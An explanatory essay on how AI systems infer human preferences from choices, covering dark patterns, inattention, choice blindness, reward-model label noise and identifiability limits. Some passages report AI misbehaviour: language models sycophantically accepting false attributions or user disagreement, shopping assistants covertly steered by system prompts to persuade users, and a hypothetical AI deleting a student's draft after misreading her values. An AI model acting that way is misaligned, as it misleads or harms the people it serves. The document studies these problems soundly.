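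Sellers can also make an offer harder to decline. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, studied manipulative interface designs, often called dark patterns, by offering people a data protection and identity theft plan. The control group could accept or decline. The mild version made the option to decline less prominent and asked people who chose it to confirm. The aggressive version added screens with a countdown and a confusingly worded question. The sign-up rates in the table come from Strahilevitz's (2022) presentation to California's privacy regulator. The last column converts the unadjusted rates into the score a learner would give the plan, relative to declining it.

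| Design | Sign-up rate | Rate if people who quit count as declining | Learned score of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | −2.09 |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | −1.05 |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | −0.32 |

The design alone raises the plan's score by almost 1.8 points. The middle column shows that some people escaped the aggressive version by abandoning the experiment. A company that logs only completed sessions would have no record of their refusals.

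Luguri and Strahilevitz found that the aggressive design provoked a backlash and the mild one didn't, so a company that wants to avoid complaints has reason to choose the mild one. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild design, so a system that learned from the resulting sign-ups would tend to misjudge their wishes more than other people's.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had volunteers install a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie consent requests during their ordinary browsing. Even when the design was not manipulative, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most, while visual tricks had smaller effects. An observer who treats all the options as equally available, however many clicks they take to reach, will overestimate how much people like cookies.

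### Inferring what the shopper noticed

Choices sometimes contain evidence about attention as well as preference. Suppose someone picks B from {A, B, C} but A from {A, B}. On the standard account she has contradicted herself, because B was available both times and removing C, which she didn't choose, shouldn't change her choice. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows what an observer can infer if the chooser has a fixed ranking but applies it only to the options she notices.

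They need one assumption about attention. Where Γ(S) is the set of options she considers when the menu is S,

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S)

A person's pattern of attention is called an attention filter if taking away an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This describes someone who looks only at the first page of search results, or only at the three cheapest suppliers. It also describes someone who decides sensibly how far to look, since losing an option she had decided to ignore gives her no reason to look at different ones.

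When C disappears, her choice changes from B to A. If she hadn't noticed C, she would have considered the same options as before and picked B again. So she noticed C and still picked B, which means she prefers B to C.

If someone chooses A when C is absent and B when C is present, the two choices don't show how she ranks A and B. She may prefer A but have overlooked it when C was there, or prefer B but have overlooked it when C was absent. If C is a decoy for B, the observer has learned only that she prefers B to C.

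Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a rival model that leads to a different conclusion. It assumes that a shopper who notices a product on a crowded shelf will also notice it on an emptier one. She picked B from three options, so she must have noticed it there, and in this model she also noticed it when there were only two. She then picked A over B, so she prefers A to B, and the observer learns nothing about C. This assumption seems at least as natural for a cluttered shelf, and the observer can't tell from the two purchases which assumption is right.

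She may also have noticed every option, in which case the change from B to A would be a genuine context effect. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* reports that people choosing among three options consider all of them. Inattention is a more plausible explanation when the menu has 30 options than when it has three.

With longer records, the method can recover preferences that simpler methods get backwards. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example with four products, which could be breakfast cereals. A shopper likes porridge best, then granola, then cornflakes, then bran flakes. The shop has two aisles, but she visits only the first, which holds two products. The shop puts cornflakes and bran flakes there whenever it has them. Granola can't share an aisle with bran flakes because both come in big boxes, and porridge gets only leftover space.

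She therefore never buys granola while bran flakes are in stock, and when the shop has only those two, she buys bran flakes. Even a cautious observer, who ranks one product above another only if the shopper never buys the second when the first is available, would put bran flakes above granola.

The changes in stock reveal the shopper's preferences. With all four cereals in stock, she buys cornflakes. When bran flakes sell out, granola moves into the first aisle and she switches to it, so she must have noticed bran flakes earlier and preferred cornflakes to them. When cornflakes sell out too, porridge moves into the first aisle and she switches to porridge, so by the same reasoning she prefers granola to cornflakes. She must therefore also prefer granola to bran flakes.

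The method works only when choices change in this way. If the shopper's choices are perfectly consistent, the observer can't tell whether she weighed every option or noticed only the one she took. The model fails if the inferred preferences form a circle, such as B over C, C over D and D over B, because no fixed ranking combined with an attention filter can explain those choices.

### Learning from the wrong menu

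Systems that learn rewards from human behaviour usually have to assume which options the person was choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), Freedman, Shah and Dragan examined what happens when this assumption is wrong. A person chooses from one set, such as the movements she could have demonstrated to a robot, but the robot interprets her choice as coming from another. Some mismatches led the robot to infer the opposite of what it should have. Under certain conditions, though, the expected loss from the mismatch was zero.

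That result is less reassuring for shopping, because the experiments mostly drew the option sets at random and sellers don't. Suppose a shopper prefers cow's milk to oat milk by 1 point, so she buys it 73% of the time when she notices both. On a messy shelf, she notices only the cow's milk on a quarter of her visits, only the oat milk on another quarter, and both on the rest. She therefore buys cow's milk 61.5% of the time. A learner that assumes she always saw both estimates a gap of 0.47 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

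Now suppose the shop earns more on oat milk and puts it at eye level, so she always notices it but overlooks the cow's milk half the time. Cow's milk falls to 36.5% of her purchases, and the learner infers that she prefers oat milk by 0.55. With more data, the learner would become more confident in this wrong ranking.

Random inattention favours neither product on average, but it makes her preferences look weaker than they are, so an assistant that has to weigh milk against price would get the trade-off wrong. Steering by a seller does favour one product, and it may be hard to detect. Uneven attention can be detected when the log-odds no longer sum to zero around a cycle of comparisons. But if a seller's design adds the same amount to one product's score in every comparison, the additions cancel around every cycle, leaving no sign of the steering.

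*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests that a robot could ask the person whether it has assumed the right options, and watch for combinations of options and feedback that look unrealistic. A shopping assistant could ask, "Did you see that they had cow's milk?" That would help if the shopper had overlooked the carton. A similar question would help less with the guest who saw both hotels but didn't know about the parking charge, so the assistant should also ask what she expected to pay.

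### Handing the shopping to an agent

An AI shopping agent could avoid some of these problems, because it can read every label on a long list and add the delivery charge to each price without getting tired. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues tested whether such agents also choose products on their merits. They built a mock online shop and had agents based on several commercial models buy products from it. Since nobody can say which product is the correct purchase, they randomly changed features of the page and measured how the purchases changed.

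The agents' choices depended strongly on a product's position. All the models favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. The agents were less likely to buy products with a "sponsored" tag and more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. Like people, they preferred lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently, but the results show that delegating a choice to an agent can replace the person's distortions with the agent's.

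The experiment listed products in random order, so agents that preferred the top row were buying on a cue unrelated to merit. The same preference might be reasonable in a real shop that lists the most relevant products first. The agents' errors may also be harder to average out than people's, because human shoppers overlook different things, while agents built on the same model favour the same column.

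Sellers can take advantage of this. Allouah and colleagues also gave a seller an AI agent that made small changes to a product's description to suit the AI buyers, and in some cases the product's market share rose substantially. This creates a problem for a learner similar to that of the oat milk at eye level. If the shop records the purchase as the customer's, it attributes to her a response to wording that she may never have read.

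The agent may also be working for the seller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a real catalogue using an AI shopping assistant or a search interface. The researchers controlled each assistant through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes and users normally don't see. In some conditions, these instructions included persuasive aims. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias, and towards which books. A developer can therefore make an assistant try to persuade users by editing a few lines of text, without changing the catalogue or the prices. To learn a reader's tastes from her choice of book, an observer would need to see those instructions as well as the conversation.

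## Do people have a preference before they are asked for one?

A hotel guest who books the more expensive of two stays because she overlooked a parking charge still wants the cheaper one, and an observer who knew what she had overlooked could work that out. Since around 1970, some psychologists have argued that people often have no such preference before they are asked for one. In their view, a person asked what she wants often puts together an answer on the spot, called a constructed preference, from whatever the question brings to mind.

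The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks people often form a preference only when they are asked for one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he illustrates this with a borrowed story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks people are often more like the third. The formulas that turn choices into scores treat people like the first, who sometimes misjudges a pitch. Simon and colleagues (2008) cite two similar comparisons. Eric Johnson and his co-authors describe preferences as invented rather than found, and John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade compare forming a preference to architecture rather than archaeology.

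### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people choosing between gambles focused most on the chances of winning, while people pricing them focused most on the sums of money. If so, they should be able to design two bets so that someone would choose one but put a higher price on the other. They tried this in the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents.

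- The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

A safe bet and a long shot were each worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but about 88% of the time they set a higher minimum selling price for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal.

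Inconsistent preferences can cost people money. A gambler might value the long shot at 16 chips and the safe bet at 10, but prefer to have the safe bet. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 16 chips, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 10. She would lose 6 chips without playing either bet. Slovic reports that some people kept to their answers and lost money this way.

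The Bradley-Terry model, which converts pairwise choices into scores, gives the two bets nearly equal scores if the observer uses the gamblers' choices. If the observer instead treats the bet with the higher price as the preferred one, the long shot's score is higher by ln(88/12), or about 2 points.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals, at least as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that people might behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. They added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists conduct the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of the participants, and still found many reversals.

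Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only about 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The rest arose because people valued the same bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them, mostly by setting too high a price on the long shot relative to their choices. A plausible reason is that people naming a price in dollars start from the dollars they could win and adjust too little for the odds. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% with non-cash prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, which supports this explanation but leaves many reversals unexplained.

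Slovic warns against treating the choice as the real preference and the price as the mistake when people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. "Overpricing" describes only the direction of the disagreement. People focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the money when pricing, and the data don't show how much weight the odds or the money should get.

### Prices based on a Social Security number

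In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her Social Security number, and then what was the most she would pay. The students knew that either answer could lead to a real purchase, under rules that gave them no reason to misstate their maximum. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor.

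However, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have only a range of acceptable prices in mind. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine, and her number is 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25. She might say yes for no particular reason. The better wine must then be worth more than $25 to her, and she keeps her later answers consistent with the first.

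Economists test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent with one another. A shopper who remembers her earlier choices and tries to stick to them will pass these tests, even if chance determined the first one. So passing doesn't show that she had a ranking of the goods before she started shopping.

To test whether unfamiliarity with the products explained the students' answers, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant 30-second noise and asked whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents or, in another group, 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the payment they would need to hear noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, although both groups knew what they were pricing. The difference persisted as people heard more of the noise.

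Attempts to repeat the product experiment have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, used random numbers from a computer and found very weak effects on the prices of similar goods and none on the prices of lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found clear anchoring in experiments with 392 undergraduates. They varied the source of the number and the setting, but neither factor explained why earlier studies had disagreed.

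*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviews 53 studies of buying and selling prices and describes strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds, found a large effect overall. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had money at stake, and both were true of the Social Security experiment. Anchors probably do change what people will pay, but a threefold difference looks unusually large.

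### Defending a choice they didn't make

If people retrieved their preferences from memory, they should notice when somebody hands them the wrong option. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at once in only 13% of 354 such trials, and even the most generous count of detections was 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice choice blindness.

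People explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile that the rejected face did not have, so the original choice had left some trace.

Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

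A false belief about a choice can also affect the next one. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people the same pairs of faces a second time. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time when there had been one, and only 44% of the time when they hadn't noticed the swap.

Older studies had also reported that people come to like what they have chosen, but the choices in those studies may have revealed a liking that an earlier rating measured badly. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face the person believes she chose. The 57% figure is safer to use here, since people who missed a swap may have cared less about that pair to begin with.

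The change in preference after a swap may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who immediately noticed 17% of swaps. Later that day, participants still rated the faces they had originally chosen above the ones they had rejected, but the gap was smaller after a swap (0.38 standard deviations) than for pairs they had only chosen between (0.68). About two weeks later, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.54. Only 25 people took part in the follow-up, but the result suggests that they returned to some earlier liking, which counts against a strong version of the constructed-preference view.

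Choice-blindness researchers don't think every preference is this pliable either. Johansson, Hall and Chater point out in *Preference Change through Choice* (2012) that no psychologist's trick would get people to favour a death sentence for themselves.

### Annotators who didn't notice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the card trick on comparisons of chatbot answers, the task annotators do to train reward models. He recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had built for training chatbots. After some choices, a new page showed an answer labelled as the participant's selection and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead.

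Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One of them had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then swapped in the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Other justifications look less like choice blindness. In 34.5% of the swaps, participants gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, without mentioning the swap. In 21% the reasons fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models sorted the reasons, and Wu checked the results by hand. Some participants may have remembered their choice and skimmed the new page, or noticed the swap and seen no point in complaining.

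Wu also tested whether language models would make steadier judges. Fifteen models, all from 2024 and 2025, compared answers and then received a message that calmly attributed the opposite choice to them. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still see their original answers in the conversation, so they only had to reread them to correct the mistake. When Wu removed the models' reasoning and left only their choices, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false attributions to accepting 52%. Most of the models also gave way when a user simply disagreed with them, a form of sycophancy.

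### What flipped labels do to a reward model

In a separate experiment, Wu took about 160,000 recorded comparisons from the same dataset, flipped some of the labels at random, and trained reward models on the result. He measured the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Flipping 16% of the labels halved this gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and flipping 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks a pair the way the human did, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

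The Bradley-Terry model helps to explain the contrast. If annotators prefer one answer with probability p, and somebody flips a share f of the labels, the recorded probability becomes

q = f + (1 − 2f) × p

If p is 73% for a pair of answers, the gap between them is 1 point. With 30% of labels flipped, q is about 59% and the gap falls to 0.37, but the better answer is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. Random flips shrink the gaps without reversing them whenever f is below one half, at least if there is enough data.

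Flipping labels changed the reward model's rankings as well as halving the signal. If it had only shrunk every gap equally, the model would still have picked the same best answer. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model ordered about 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. The model reordered 40% of test pairs when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 23% when he flipped the 30% with the largest gaps.

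Developers might not notice the damage. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers, then judged the picks with the model trained on the original labels. When half of the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random, as expected from labels that contain no information. But the scores from the model trained on those flipped labels kept rising as it had more candidates to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

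Wu's participants had already made their choices before the answers were swapped. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, so a developer would have recorded those choices correctly. Someone who misses a swap is weakly attached to her judgement or remembers it poorly, but she may still have judged well. The 91% figure is therefore not a share of bad labels, and it can't be compared with the 33% of bad labels that is enough to do serious harm.

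An annotator who misses a swap may still be consistent in her choices. The people in Johansson and colleagues' second experiment on faces missed most of the swaps, yet they repeated 93% of their choices when nothing had been swapped. An equivalent test would show annotators the same pairs of answers again after a few weeks, which Wu lists as future work. He also notes that professional annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen, and that annotators usually don't have to write justifications.

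Wu's result for close pairs also needs care, because he flipped the labels on all of the closest 30% of pairs. An annotator who can't decide between two answers in effect picks at random, so about half of her choices will match the original label. Indecision on those pairs would flip only about 15% of all labels. A consistent bias would be closer to Wu's test, for example if the page layout made longer answers look better. More labels would average out random choices but not such a bias, which is probably the most serious consequence of constructed preferences for reward models.

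### Preferences that people discover with practice

Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals, later proposed an alternative, the discovered-preference hypothesis. It holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices express them. On this account, the casino gamblers and the business students were beginners at an odd task, and psychologists were wrong to generalise from them.

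Slovic's own review contains some support for this. Two teams of economists, in 1990 and 1994, eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In an earlier experiment, letting people trade the bets had not been enough.

A person who loses money every time she contradicts herself has a reason to become consistent, whether or not she had a preference to discover. One way to tell the difference is to show some people a high anchor and others a low one. If practice uncovers a preference that was already there, the two groups should end up with similar prices. In Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment, the groups' prices still differed after nine rounds, though nobody was penalised for inconsistency.

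Familiarity may matter more than penalties. Fudenberg and colleagues mention the argument that people with enough experience have fairly fixed preferences for common goods, and their weak results fit it. A shopper who has bought milk 100 times very likely has a preference about milk. An annotator comparing two answers about Lucifer, a subject she has never thought about, may well not have a preference until she reads them. So it seems reasonable to trust inferences from everyday purchases more than those from one-off comparisons, although even the shopper may have no settled view of how much extra she would pay for oat milk.

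### Predicting choices and knowing values

People's past choices are a fairly good guide to their next ones, which they would not be if people made up a new preference for every question. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 similar choices. An agent given a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and the results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

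The difference of three percentage points is statistically clear but small, and much of the accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the individual, since an agent with no information about the person predicted 65% of the choices. Written instructions worked better than choices for 28% of people. Participants couldn't tell which would work better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

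Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to the difficulty of writing instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the agent that followed them predicted 73% of the new choices. The choices therefore contained a pattern that words could convey, even if people struggled to describe it themselves. This counts against the idea that their answers were arbitrary.

The experiment doesn't show that the pattern in people's choices reflects what they value. Both halves asked the same kind of question in the same session, so any habit that this kind of question encourages would appear in both. The casino gamblers were predictable too. An observer who had learned their habits could predict that most of them would put a higher price on the long shot, including most of those who chose the safe bet, but still wouldn't know which bet to get for them.

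The test also favours choices as evidence, because it judges success by further choices. Suppose a woman writes that she wants to take fewer risks, then keeps gambling as before. Her instructions would score badly, even though they might describe what she wants better than her choices do. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices differ.

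An agent that has both a person's choices and instructions still has to act when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang gave agents both. When they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

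## Can a better model of human error separate values from mistakes?

If someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, her behaviour is a misleading guide to her values. The Boltzmann rule treats her errors as random, so it implies that she values smoking, and each cigarette strengthens that conclusion. An observer who understood temptation might conclude otherwise. Since about 2015, researchers have tried to replace random error with models of the particular mistakes people make, so that they can infer people's values from their behaviour.

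### Inferring a taste and a temptation together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models errors caused by false beliefs and by temptation. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. People who discount this way can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

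Suppose k is 1, and a woman values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut at 5. The café is five minutes away, and she passes a donut shop after three. When she sets out, the café counts for 10/6, or about 1.67, and the donut for 5/4, or 1.25, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the shop, the donut counts for its full 5 and the café, still two minutes away, for only about 3.33, so she buys the donut. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive, because she doesn't foresee her own change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same tastes would foresee it and might take a six-minute route that avoids the shop, since the café would then count for 10/7, or about 1.43, which is still more than the donut's 1.25.

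To infer tastes from routes, a computer program tests many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and naivety. It calculates how likely the observed route is under each combination and gives more weight to those that make it more likely. A woman who sets off towards the café and ends up with a donut is probably either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, or she wouldn't have set off towards it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop.

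In one experiment, 50 people saw three trips by the same person, who ate donuts twice and once took the long way round to the café. Under a model with only random error, she prefers donuts and the café trip was a slip. The program of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 59% that she prefers the café, and 54% of the participants thought she did, with a margin of error of 7 points. The program roughly matched human judgement, but neither figure was far from 50%. Success here was measured by agreement with human judgement, and Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

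Later researchers modelled other errors. A known bias can make behaviour more informative, as *Human irrationality* (2021) shows with a person who faces a dangerous hole between two rewards. A rational person walks away whichever reward she likes better, but an optimist risks the hole and heads for her favourite, revealing which one she prefers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers which objects people overlook when they plan, including in real driving scenarios. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, and prove that an observer can recover their preferences in some settings but not others.

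### Three explanations for one carton

In all this work, researchers decide beforehand what kinds of error to look for. An observer who doesn't do this has to infer both what a person wants and how she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't determine both from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. All her skill, bias and confusion belong to the planner. If her policy is π, then

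p(R) = π

The observer sees π and wants to know R. Suppose a shopper takes oat milk whenever the shop has both oat and cow's milk. At least three planner-reward pairs fit this behavior.

| How she chooses | Reward for oat milk | Reward for cow's milk | What she would want an assistant to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Oat milk |
| Takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cow's milk |
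| Takes oat milk regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

The second row describes someone like Rubinstein and Salant's man, who always picks what makes him least happy. The third describes someone who acts purely out of habit and has no preferences. Any reward function is compatible with π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

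### Why more data and simpler explanations don't help

More data can't choose between the rows, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, including any an experimenter could create. Moving the oat milk to another shelf or adding a decoy reveals more of π, but both pairs predict the same response. Asking the shopper what she likes doesn't solve the problem either, because her answer is one more action, and the observer needs some reason to think that her answers reflect what she wants.

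This ambiguity is worse than the one in the Bradley-Terry model. There, choices determine only the difference between two scores, but that is enough to conclude that oat milk is better.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some bad explanations come very close to that limit. A program that describes what the shopper does needs only another line or two to add that she does it whatever the reward. A different short addition makes her perfectly rational by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Under that reward, a sweetened carton she grabbed by mistake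 counts as what she wanted.

A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, such as how much an irrelevant number raises what she will pay for chocolate or for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer than the bad explanations. They do show that reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell even whether she likes or hates oat milk. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is short, but only if they already knew that answer.

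### What a few assumptions can do

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. By this they mean beliefs that cannot be learned from behaviour alone, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of a red-faced person shouting insults. Observers assume that this person is angry and that the anger isn't a good thing. Trusting a person's own verdict after reflection could be another such assumption.

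People only partly share these normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument. A developer who builds in normative assumptions therefore has to decide whose to use.

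The theorem rules out inference with no assumptions, but fairly weak assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. If the observer assumes only that the shopper gets what she wants more often than she would by choosing at random, the observer can rule out the second and third rows of the table. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another modest assumption. In the models it covers, the observer can identify the reward exactly if they know one way of behaving that would earn an average reward of zero in every situation. This fixes the zero point of the scale, but the observer still has to accept the model's account of how people choose.

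An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows that assuming people are roughly rational is not always enough to identify what they value. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be calling because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and she thinks his confidence means he has the winning cards. Both explanations make her roughly rational, but the rewards they attribute to her in this hand are exact opposites.

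Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would probably settle the matter, if we assume she pursues the same aim in the same way in both games. That assumption is also normative, but most people would accept it. With a suitable assumption, experiments become useful again. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers people with confirmation bias, who give too much weight to evidence for what they already believe. It proves that an observer can never separate this bias from their preferences just by watching them, but can do so with a series of trials in which every reward is zero. Presumably any pattern that remains when nothing is at stake comes from the bias. The method fails for biases that don't depend on the person's beliefs.

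### Learning the errors from data

If developers can't list all human errors, perhaps a neural network could learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated people who moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some were perfectly rational, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a few steps ahead or misjudged risks. Half of them also made random errors.

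The network had to learn a planner from 8,000 examples of behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that each simulated person planned the same way on every grid, but this alone doesn't rule out the planner with reversed signs. They therefore added a second assumption, in two versions. In one, they first trained the network on 7,000 grids labelled with the rewards, so it could learn how the person planned. In the other, they provided no rewards, but started with a network that imitated a rational planner and then adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

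Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards. The version with known rewards scored 89% on average, and the version that started from rationality scored 86%. Without the rational starting point, the score fell to 3%. The network could still fit the behaviour, but nothing steered it towards the right rewards, as the theorem would suggest.

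Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the accuracy gained by learning people's errors was smaller than the accuracy lost by planning with an imprecise neural network. That was true when the simulated people made no random errors. An exact planner that wrongly assumed perfect rationality then scored 96% on average, against 87% for the network with known rewards. When the simulated people also made random errors, the exact planner's average fell to 48%, while the network's was 92%. Real people do make random errors, so the case for learning looks somewhat better than the paper's summary suggests, and a more precise network would strengthen it. But the experiments included no real people, who probably plan differently when they buy milk than when they choose a career.

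### When the assumed errors are slightly wrong

A plausible but mistaken account of someone's errors can do harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

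Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how wrong the standard models can be before they lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose an observer applies the Boltzmann rule to someone who doesn't follow it, but who takes every action at least occasionally. The best actions under the inferred reward are still guaranteed to be right if, in every situation, the person's most frequent action is the best one, whatever the exact pattern of their errors. Without that condition, the guarantee doesn't hold. The shopper who prefers cow's milk but overlooks it half the time fails to meet it, and so would a woman who prefers the café but usually stops for donuts.

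An assistant may also need to know which of two imperfect plans is better. The observer can be sure of ranking every plan correctly only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, although the observer can be wrong about β, the measure of her reliability. If the observer's model assumes perfect choices, any departure from them can make the ranking wrong.

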